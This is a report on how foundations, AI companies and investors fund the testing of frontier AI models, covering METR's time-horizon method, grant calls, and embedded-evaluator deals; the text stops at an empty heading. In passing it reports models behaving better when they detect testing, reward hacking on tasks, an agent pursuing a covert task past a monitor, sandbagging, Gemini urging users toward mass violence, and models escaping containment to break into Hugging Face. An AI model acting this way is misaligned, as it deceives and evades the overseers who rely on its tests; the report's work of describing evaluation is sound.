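# How philanthropic and industry funding shapes the testing of frontier AI models

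## What testing a frontier AI model involves and who does it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Developers and outsiders test them to learn what they can do, how they behave and whether they could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone break into a computer network or by acting outside human control. Testing requires skilled people, software, computing power and permission to use the models. Foundations, AI companies, investors and governments provide these resources or the money for them, and their choices affect which tests exist and who runs them.

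Practitioners call the whole process of measuring a model an evaluation. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, uses the term to cover the test conditions, the tasks, the grading and how testers report results. The narrower term "benchmark" means a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Two teams can get different scores on the same benchmark if they use different tools and budgets.

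### Why decisions depend on the results

Experts disagree widely about how capable AI will become and how soon. If-then commitments are one way to act despite this disagreement. A developer promises to take a specific step, such as tightening security or pausing training, if a model passes a stated capability threshold. Sceptics and people worried about AI can both accept such a promise, because the developer has to act only if the capability appears. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

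Anthropic's policy sets such a threshold, which the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026 it reported that it had not reached the threshold. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, spent 11 weeks checking, and estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Iron Makes Iron*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that days before METR published, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own definition.

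In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to request access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to reduce a risk, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its powers only when those are not enough.

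The EU's act recommends but does not require that developers hire an outside tester, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In the United States, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a voluntary promise to President Trump in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers try hard to make it succeed. If a model is good at hacking, its developer might train it to refuse certain requests from the general public. A low score is harder to interpret, because it is reassuring only if the testers elicited the model's best performance.

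Propensity evaluations test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A model may be able to deceive its users but almost never do so. One problem with these tests, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better in tests. METR has been considering highly realistic simulations and methods for detecting when a model is reasoning about being tested, though it was unsure whether simulations could be realistic enough. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models that think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research is less pessimistic, and told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue some long-term goal.

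Tests of safeguards examine the defences around a model, taking its abilities as given. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents (models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps) and found several new vulnerabilities. In another experiment, METR gave an agent an ordinary software task and a covert one, while a different model monitored its actions and tried to flag the covert work. The monitor's success rate depended on the relative strength of the two models.

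### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's "time horizon" measurements, which are capability evaluations of agents doing software work, are a convenient example because METR has published the details of nearly every stage.

Testers first choose what to measure, which takes time from people who understand the danger in question. METR chose autonomy, or how much an agent can accomplish by itself. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, so that high scores go with strong real-world performance and low scores with weak performance. A difficult test can still lack construct validity, so Coefficient Giving prefers tests of a specific dangerous ability, such as attacking computer systems, over tests of a general precursor such as coding.

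Programmers and subject experts then write the tasks. For the original measurement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script. A much longer one, which takes about eight hours, is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. A computer can score every task automatically, which keeps grading cheap but excludes a good deal of work whose quality only a person can judge. Tasks also need upkeep. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get the score without doing the job, which evaluators call reward hacking.

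A model's 60 percent success rate means little without knowing how hard the tasks are for people, so testers use a human baseline, a record of how well and how fast people of known skill do the same tasks. METR's baselines came from professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. In a later study, which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*, METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled work. At that rate the baselines would have cost about $380,000, though the actual cost may have been quite different. METR used only successful attempts to measure how long a task takes people, and just 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

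The baseline is also the part of the method that critics attack most readily. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that it rests on a very small and biased sample of people. Kwa and colleagues themselves found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, but might take someone who knows the project only minutes. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the 2026 suite that should take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

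Testing a model also requires software that gives it the task and the tools, runs it in an isolated environment and records what it does. METR wrote its own program, Vivaria, in 2023, and later moved to Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute. When METR ran five models on the same tasks in both, two of them did significantly better in Vivaria. A model's score can therefore depend on the test conditions, although the overall effect on METR's estimates was small.

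The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing power and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools and manages its steps) and fix spurious failures before running the separate, larger set of tasks used to measure the model's ability. It is hard to predict how much elicitation will improve results. Coefficient Giving cites one study in which fine-tuning raised GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points, while improvements to the agent built around it made no significant difference. With OpenAI's o1-preview, however, METR got much better results by changing the scaffold. Testers' access to a model also limits what they can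 try. For an unreleased model, METR must set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. For a model with downloadable weights, it must find a host that retains no data, so that its private tasks do not leak.

The full test consists of six runs on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory they take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair, and METR starts again. This stage mainly requires computing power, and its cost depends heavily on the kind of task. In the study that The Decoder covered, where agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, METR allowed up to $10,000 per run.

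Software does the first round of grading. Language models, keyword searches and staff then look for reward hacking, and several human reviewers check the suspicious runs and settle any change of score. The results go into a logistic regression:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The analysis finds the values of h and β that best fit the agent's record. If a task takes exactly h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works, and the agent does not necessarily have an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of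 about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR reports its results as estimates with wide margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate on the 2026 suite was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Testing takes at least one to two weeks from set-up to result. Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. That leaves little time to fix a broken task or make a second attempt at elicitation.

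Tests eventually saturate, which means that models score so high that a benchmark no longer tells them apart or shows how capable they are. METR called its enlarged suite nearly saturated within weeks of releasing it, and since May 2026 has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An update published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. For now, at least, human experts still have to spend time inventing good tests.

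### Who runs the tests

Organised outside testing of frontier models is only a few years old. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group under Paul Christiano, hired Beth Barnes in 2022 and incubated a team named ARC Evals to explore independent evaluation (PulseAugur, *ARC Evals is now METR*). In March 2023 the team reported on informal pilot evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude, done under confidentiality agreements. OpenAI did not let the team fine-tune GPT-4, and nobody had formally committed to acting on the findings. The same year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. ARC Evals left ARC in late 2023 and became METR. By then it had also outlined "responsible scaling policies", in which a company ties its safeguards to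 measured capabilities. Many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea.

Governments began testing frontier models at about the same time. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute; its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024 the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, partly with biology and hacking benchmarks that philanthropists had helped fund.

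AI companies have their own testing teams, which have the easiest access to unreleased models. OpenAI's team, for example, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. Among outside organisations, METR focuses on autonomy and loss of control, Apollo Research on whether models scheme against the people overseeing them, and SecureBio on biology. Commercial firms are newer to this work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside the AI company with access close to an employee's. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR he estimates that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

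What evaluators test is also changing. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot on the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* argues that, for risks from misaligned AI, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. Evaluators need information from inside the company to do this, and a larger budget alone does not give them access to it.

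Foundations and individual donors pay mainly through grants and gifts, some of which go through pooled funds that combine several donors' money. AI companies pay their own staff, hire contractors and give evaluators free use of their models. Investors fund both the AI companies and firms that sell testing. Governments fund their institutes and buy outside help. METR gets money from foundations, individuals, pooled funds, the British institute and a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model time from them.

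## What foundations pay for and how they choose

Foundations pay for the testing of AI models in two main ways. They issue requests for proposals, in which the funder publicly sets out what it will pay for and how it will choose among applicants, or they give money to an organisation and let its staff make most of the spending decisions. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, does both. The requests it issued under its old name in 2023 and 2025 show in some detail what a large donor wants from a test.

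### The 2023 call for benchmarks of agents

When Open Philanthropy opened its first call in November 2023, some experts were predicting that agents built from large language models would outperform professionals at virtually every task within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks could not resolve this disagreement, because even a perfect score would not show how close a model was to doing a person's job. Most posed self-contained questions, and the few that tested agents relied mainly on games or small tasks such as looking up a fact on the web. Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would make sceptics take the risks more seriously and a low score would reassure people who feared an imminent catastrophe.

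It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project for six months to two years, and the money could cover computing and paid use of models. Academics, nonprofits and independent researchers could apply, and so could companies, if their grants were restricted to the project.

Open Philanthropy judged proposals mainly by "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale. For construct validity, it preferred tasks from real occupations and held games to a higher standard, since skill at chess has no obvious bearing on what a model could do in the economy. At least some tasks had to be consequential, which meant roughly that an expert in a lucrative and fairly common occupation would need a few hours or more to do them. It wanted a continuous scale because scores on several earlier benchmarks had jumped from under 10 percent to over 50 percent with little warning. Partial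 credit and a range of difficulty might help, but Open Philanthropy said it was unsure how to make scores rise gradually in practice.

The funder was willing to accept tasks that could cost thousands of dollars each to run, grading by people, and results that varied between runs. A test might need only ten or twenty tasks, whereas WebArena, a well-known benchmark of web errands, has 812. Such a test resembles real work more closely, but its scores are noisier and it costs more for anyone who runs it later.

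The call excluded projects to build better agents, tests of a bare model answering questions, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and work on models' values, ethics or fairness. Researchers who wanted to study the real-world effects of language models more broadly could apply to a sister call, which Open Philanthropy closed in May 2024 after only $2 million in grants. Open Philanthropy considered the risk that a good benchmark might help developers build dangerous AI sooner, but decided that the programme's benefits outweighed it.

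### The 2025 call

Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy announced a second call for proposals, open until 1 April, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It covered benchmarks, the science of evaluation and outsiders' access to models, but the benchmarks now had to relate to global catastrophic risks, such as threats to billions of lives.

The text of the call, which is on Coefficient Giving's website, sets several requirements for a benchmark:

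- It must measure an ability that matters in a plausible route to catastrophe.
- It must test agents working without human guidance.
- It must have construct validity, preferably through tasks that resemble professionals' work and that someone would have to master to cause the harm in question.
- It must be hard enough to resist saturation, which probably requires tasks that take world-class experts days or more.
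- The team must follow good scientific practice. For example, it should keep some test questions private, check whether models do better on the public ones, and document the prompts and tools it used.

Other features were only bonuses, including compatibility with the Inspect software, finely graded scoring (one of the three Cs in 2023), and comparisons with human professionals and novices. An applicant could therefore qualify without a human baseline.

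Open Philanthropy wanted research into the science of evaluation to make scores easier to interpret and predict. It asked how much prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning improve a model, whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones, and whether anyone could detect that a developer had trained a model to do badly on a particular test of dangerous abilities. In this area, applicants could study harmless abilities if the findings might transfer to risky ones.

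The part on access and infrastructure called for work on what outside auditors need to know about a model and how a company could give them access without making the model easier to steal. It also called for common standards for running and reporting tests, and ways for a developer to prove a claim about a model without handing over the model itself.

The paperwork was light. An expression of interest was supposed to take an hour at most, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within three weeks, usually without feedback. Applicants who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, which would take two to six hours if they already knew what they wanted to do, and waited up to three more weeks. A grant investigator then took over. According to Open Philanthropy's general guide for applicants, investigators talk to the applicant and others, ask for written materials and write up the case for internal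 discussion, with more scrutiny for larger grants. Staff sometimes consult outside advisers, but the investigator's judgement clearly counts for a lot.

The people involved also know one another. Beth Barnes of METR and the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto commented on a draft of the 2023 call. Liang later led a project funded by that call, and Hashimoto led one funded by the 2025 call. Ajeya Cotra, who drafted much of the 2023 text, now works on METR's technical staff. Because the field has so few experienced test designers, a funder that wants expert advice will often have to ask likely applicants.

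### Where the money from the calls went

Open Philanthropy closed the 2023 call in July 2024, after awarding $25 million in grants. The money helped pay for LAB-Bench and Cybench, the biology and hacking benchmarks that the British and American institutes used in 2024.

Seven grants, worth $10.8 million in total, are described as coming from the 2023 call. Four of them, worth $7.5 million, are for hacking benchmarks. The largest of the four was $2.9 million for Liang's project, according to *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* by Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy's *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, *University of Maryland LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* and *University of Illinois Foundation LLM Hacking Benchmarks* list the other three at $2.1 million, $1.7 million and $800,000. The rest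 of the call's $25 million may be divided differently.

The remaining three grants fund benchmarks for research and software engineering. The Center for Open Science received $1.7 million to test how well models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research (Open Philanthropy's *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*). Arvind Narayanan's project on AI research and development received $863,000 (*Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark*), and Koushik Sen's team received $740,000 (*University of California, Berkeley Software Engineering Benchmark*).

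The page for the 2025 call gives no total, but Good Ventures lists two grants from June 2025 as funded through the call. The larger, described in *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*, gives a team led by Dawn Song $3.4 million over three years to test models on every stage of a cyberattack. The other, described in *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*, gives Hashimoto $1.9 million over two years to develop measurements that are less distorted by factors such as a model's style.

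A week before the deadline, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *Evals projects I’d like to see* that many strong applications for benchmarks had arrived, but that plenty of work on access and the science of evaluation was still neglected. The staff member was most interested in access and also wanted a standard way to report test conditions, such as the tools, time and computing power a model had. One reader worried that measuring the gains from better prompting and tools would help developers make models more capable, and suggested studying an old model instead. The staff member liked the idea but replied that only work on frontier models shows how high their scores can go.

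Foundations did fund work on access, but apparently not through the 2025 call. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $10.9 million in June 2025 for OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The grant is for testing frontier models in secure enclaves, sealed-off parts of a processor where an evaluator can run a test on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. It is more than double the ceiling of the 2025 call, and its description on Good Ventures' website does not mention the call. Open Philanthropy also recommended $615,000 for Daniel Kang at Illinois to work on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. That grant came from a separate call on AI governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits*.

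### Larger gifts to organisations

Some of the largest sums have gone to organisations rather than to single benchmarks. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors hosted by the conference organiser TED, committed about $38 million to Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. The Audacious Project's donors include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation (RAND, 2024). RAND took on misuse of AI by people, and METR autonomy. They planned to test each new generation of frontier models before release and to share their tools so that new organisations could start testing more easily. METR's share was about $17 million (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In September 2025 Open Philanthropy added $10 million over three years for RAND's part (Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*).

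METR has grown quickly since then. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of the nonprofit's tax filing, shows $13.6 million in contributions for 2024, nearly all of its revenue, and $8.2 million in expenses, about half of which went on salaries. In August 2026 METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. Donors may pay this out over several years, but even over five years it would come to slightly more per year than METR's whole income in 2024. METR plans to use the money partly for work beyond capability tests, such as assessing companies' monitoring systems and investigating incidents. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

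Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, relies far more on a single donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving's donations since 2022 total $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026, and make up about 96 percent of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Most of this is general support, which also pays for research on chips, data centres and economic effects. Only a few of the listed donations are specifically for tests, such as $70,000 from Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath and $200,000 from the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner for a pilot of a new benchmark. Epoch lists its paid work for companies and governments separately.

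Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, works on a much smaller scale. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) describes five grants worth almost $1.2 million. Three of them, worth $763,000, were for evaluation. The nonprofit FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to develop tests of manipulation for the EU's AI Office before its enforcement powers began in August. The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results, based on a data format that lets people compare results across models and companies. Of the other two grants, one paid for a British think tank's polling and communications to defend the country's AI safety institutions. The other went to a group that coordinates about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. Founders Pledge reasoned that better tests are of little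 use if governments dismantle the institutions that rely on them.

### How much of the safety budget goes to evaluation

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) estimated that evaluations and benchmarks received 68 percent of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy had granted for technical AI safety that year as of October. Its author downloaded the grants database, excluded policy grants and sorted the rest by topic, relying mostly on the grants' names. The analysis took a few hours, and the author warned that it definitely contained errors.

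The broad picture is plausible, though the share may be too low. Sixty-eight percent of $28 million is $19 million, less than the $25 million that Open Philanthropy reported for the 2023 call, which closed that July. Some grants may not yet have appeared in the database, or the author may have filed them under another heading.

The high share partly reflects a drop in other technical grants, so it does not by itself show that evaluation crowded out other research. In the same tally, those other grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Had they stayed at their 2023 level, the $19 million for evaluation would have been about 30 percent of the total. Most of that $19 million came from a single call, so the figure is a poor guide to later years, especially as Open Philanthropy had a separate call for technical safety research by 2025.

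### What the grants buy

Many of these grants, including three smaller ones, have published descriptions that show what the money was for. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to pay for one more engineer on HELM, Stanford's project for running many different tests on language models. A project under Owain Evans on whether models are aware of their own situation received a little over $400,000 for salaries, office space and computing (Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research*). Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 in July 2026 for computing alone.

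| What the money buys | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and benchmarks | Seven grants from the 2023 call; Berkeley's cyberattack benchmark; manipulation tests at FAR.AI and Apart; Epoch's pilot benchmark | $15.1 million |
| Access methods | OpenMined's secure enclaves; zero-knowledge proofs at Illinois | $11.6 million |
| Better measurement | Hashimoto's project at Stanford | $1.9 million |
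| Computing | Epoch's computing budget | $600,000 |
| Staff and running costs of one study | Evans's project | $400,000 |
| Evaluation software | An engineer for HELM | $250,000 |
| Upkeep of an existing test | FrontierMath improvements | $70,000 |
| Reporting standards | EvalEval's dashboard | $63,000 |
| Human baselines | No separate grant | None |

The table leaves out general support, which is larger than everything in it and pays for a good deal of staff time. It also covers less than half of the money from the 2023 call. The low figures for computing and staff are misleading for these reasons, and because most projects pay for both out of a grant for something else. The 2023 call explicitly allowed spending on computing. Coefficient Giving also supports programmes that train new staff, such as MATS. Its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* says MATS trains more than 100 aspiring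 safety researchers a year.

Reporting standards, upkeep and human baselines look more genuinely neglected. Open Philanthropy invited proposals on reporting in 2025, but the only grant covered here that is mainly for reporting came from Founders Pledge, and it was the smallest of that funder's five grants. The shortage matters because, as Founders Pledge notes, nobody can build on results that are not comparable. Human baselines are expensive, as METR's were, and teams generally have to pay for them out of grants for building tasks. Access methods have received a lot of money, but nearly all of it went to one organisation.

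### How ideas about risk decide which abilities get tested

A funder has to decide which harms it is worried about before it can choose a test. In 2023 Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether AI agents could kill thousands of people, greatly speed up research, or replace people in large parts of the labour market, so a software engineering benchmark fitted its call for proposals. By 2025 it no longer treated labour replacement as a priority in its own right. Its new list of priorities drew on work by Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, and had four items: automating AI research, mastering unfamiliar adversarial environments, undermining human oversight (for example by scheming or persuasion), and hacking.

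AI research is on the list of priorities partly as an early warning. Open Philanthropy argued that models will probably become good at it before they become good at research in biology, chemistry or weapons, because AI experiments give quick feedback, need little physical work and resemble much of the available training data. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to improve this ability. If the argument is right, testing models on AI research can warn of several dangers at once, but the warning would come too late if models became good at some dangerous part of biology first. Biology is not a separate priority on the list, although applicants could propose testing any ability if they showed that a specific route to catastrophe required it.

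Theories of risk also affect how testers design a task. For hacking, Open Philanthropy preferred tests that focus on the hardest steps in an attack and produce scores that people can compare with the abilities of particular kinds of attackers. Cybench measures skills that lead up to a catastrophic attack, but not, for example, the ability to find the most valuable unknown software flaws. Berkeley's project on the full course of an attack closely fits this newer aim.

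People who want to test for other risks have to find money elsewhere. The 2023 call did not cover tests of discrimination, or of how easily users can talk a model out of refusing. Founders Pledge chose manipulation, a less popular risk, partly because Google was the only major developer whose safety framework tracked it as a formal capability. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when asked directly. FAR.AI's disclosure led Google to build its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

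Some critics reject the idea that knowing more about dangerous abilities will make anyone safer. The 2024 tally raised the worry that the world would learn exactly when frightening AI systems emerge and then do nothing about them. A commenter named Søren wrote under the announcement of the 2025 call that AI companies' safety frameworks were "safety-washing" and that no useful decision could follow from tests like Cybench. Open Philanthropy's representative replied that companies were not the main audience and that voluntary frameworks should not govern these decisions in the long run. The representative called Cybench a useful but imperfect measure that already informs policy proposals, and conceded that such tests must become harder and more robust before anyone can rely on them.

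## How AI companies and investors pay for testing

AI companies need tests to apply their own safety frameworks, and they support outsiders who supply some of them through open calls, a joint fund, contracts and free use of their models. Investors also finance firms that sell testing. A foundation that pays for a test mainly gets public knowledge in return, while an AI company can also use the results to find where its next model needs work.

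### Anthropic's 2024 call for evaluations

In July 2024 Anthropic invited outside organisations to propose evaluations that it might fund. The call, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, covered most of the dangers that interest foundations, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, self-replication and deception. Anthropic wanted these tests partly to determine which of its AI Safety Levels a model had reached. The company's policy defines these levels and sets safety and security requirements for each.

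Anthropic also had broader interests than Open Philanthropy, whose 2023 call had excluded work on fairness and refusals. Anthropic asked for tests of discrimination, people's dependence on AI, and how well automated filters identify harmful answers. It wanted capability tests in more languages, and tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks that would challenge even graduate students.

Anthropic also offered to pay for tools. Few people have both expertise in a subject and the coding and AI experience needed to write a good test, so Anthropic wanted software that would let experts write tests without coding. It also wanted large sets of answers with known correct scores, to check how reliably models grade other models. It hoped to run regular trials with thousands of participants, comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not, and would support software and networks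 of motivated volunteers for those trials.

Anthropic preferred tests with 1,000 or 10,000 tasks to tests with 100, and wanted them to run automatically with little set-up, although it would consider small tests of high quality. Open Philanthropy had been willing to fund tests of ten or twenty tasks that cost thousands of dollars each to run. They probably differed because a developer has to repeat its tests on every new model. Anthropic also acknowledged that existing tests were weak. When a model scored highly on a test of a dangerous ability, experts usually concluded that the score was not enough to worry them.

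Anthropic's teams reviewed proposals as they arrived and chose the projects. Successful applicants could consult its specialists, including the red team, which looks for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in its models. Foundations rarely give test designers that kind of advice, but the advice also gave Anthropic some influence over the design of tests for its own models.

The results of the call are hard to trace because Anthropic named no budget and does not seem to have published a list of funded projects. Epoch AI lists a "small pilot for new benchmark" for Anthropic in 2024, which may have come from the call.

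### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In October 2023 they set up the AI Safety Fund with the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund totals more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which does not say how much came from the companies.

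An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The first round of grants, in April 2024, went to researchers the fund had approached, and paid for new ways to evaluate the abilities and risks of frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* states that projects could study only models that companies had already deployed, so the fund could not help outsiders test a model before its release.

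The second round began in late 2024 with open calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They received over $5 million in total, an average of a little over $450,000 each.

Judging by their titles, about seven of the 11 projects test models or measure how much models help people. SecureBio, for example, is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing people's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools, and the firm Nemesys Insights is combining a benchmark with a similar study. Foundations have seldom made separate grants for such studies, so the fund has filled a small part of that gap. The remaining projects include a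 detector for engineered proteins and monitors that watch AI agents for signs of scheming.

Meridian, the outside body that used to hand out the fund's money, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, an association of AI companies, has managed the fund directly ever since. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research. If the fund's total is close to $10 million, less than $5 million can be left.

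### Free use of models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access to models and free tokens, the units of text that companies use to charge for model use. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several companies have kept this access open even when METR was not evaluating anything for them, and listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives.

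METR has not put a dollar value on the free use of models it gets from AI companies. The value could be considerable, since METR has allowed up to $10,000 per run in some experiments. The companies probably spend less than the list price to provide this use, which makes it a cheap way for them to support testing. They also decide which models to offer and can withdraw the offer.

METR has become stricter about donations. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at an employee's direction.

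A company can get an outside assessment without paying for the labour if it gives the assessors access. In August 2026 OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate how its models had escaped containment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNBC (2026) reported that METR accepted no payment, so its own funders presumably covered the cost. Similarly, Anthropic is giving a METR team access close to an employee's, and METR and other nonprofits plan to use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation there. Philanthropy can therefore subsidise work that a very rich company might otherwise have to buy.

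### Contracts

Epoch AI tries to avoid such a subsidy by charging its clients at least as much as industry consultants would. It puts any profit into its own work, mainly public research. OpenAI hired it to develop the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and in 2026 to audit the benchmark's data and build a verifier for a related set of unsolved problems. Epoch has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. When it considers a client, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It does not list the prices of these contracts.

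On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Accenture to build capacity for independent evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, check whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards.

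The embedded evaluators will be able to follow a model through training, see how the company makes decisions and talk to employees. They are supposed to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and they can report incidents. But there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and the two companies are still working out many of the details.

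Spread evenly over the five years, each company's investment would be $200 million a year. Anthropic's annual share would be about 15 times what METR received in contributions in 2024. However, the companies said only that they "expect" to invest these sums, and "capacity" could include recruitment, training and software. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it would prefer a different system in the long run. It has not said how much of its $1 billion will go to Accenture.

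Accenture gets a large customer and experience that it can sell elsewhere. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive, and that Anthropic plans to use other evaluators and Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. Anthropic had earlier announced an agreement under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These business ties raise the question of whether Accenture can evaluate Anthropic independently.

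OpenAI may follow with contracts of its own. In an October post that CNBC quoted, it wrote that it was completing agreements with outside safety assessors and would give details within weeks.

### Evaluators backed by investors

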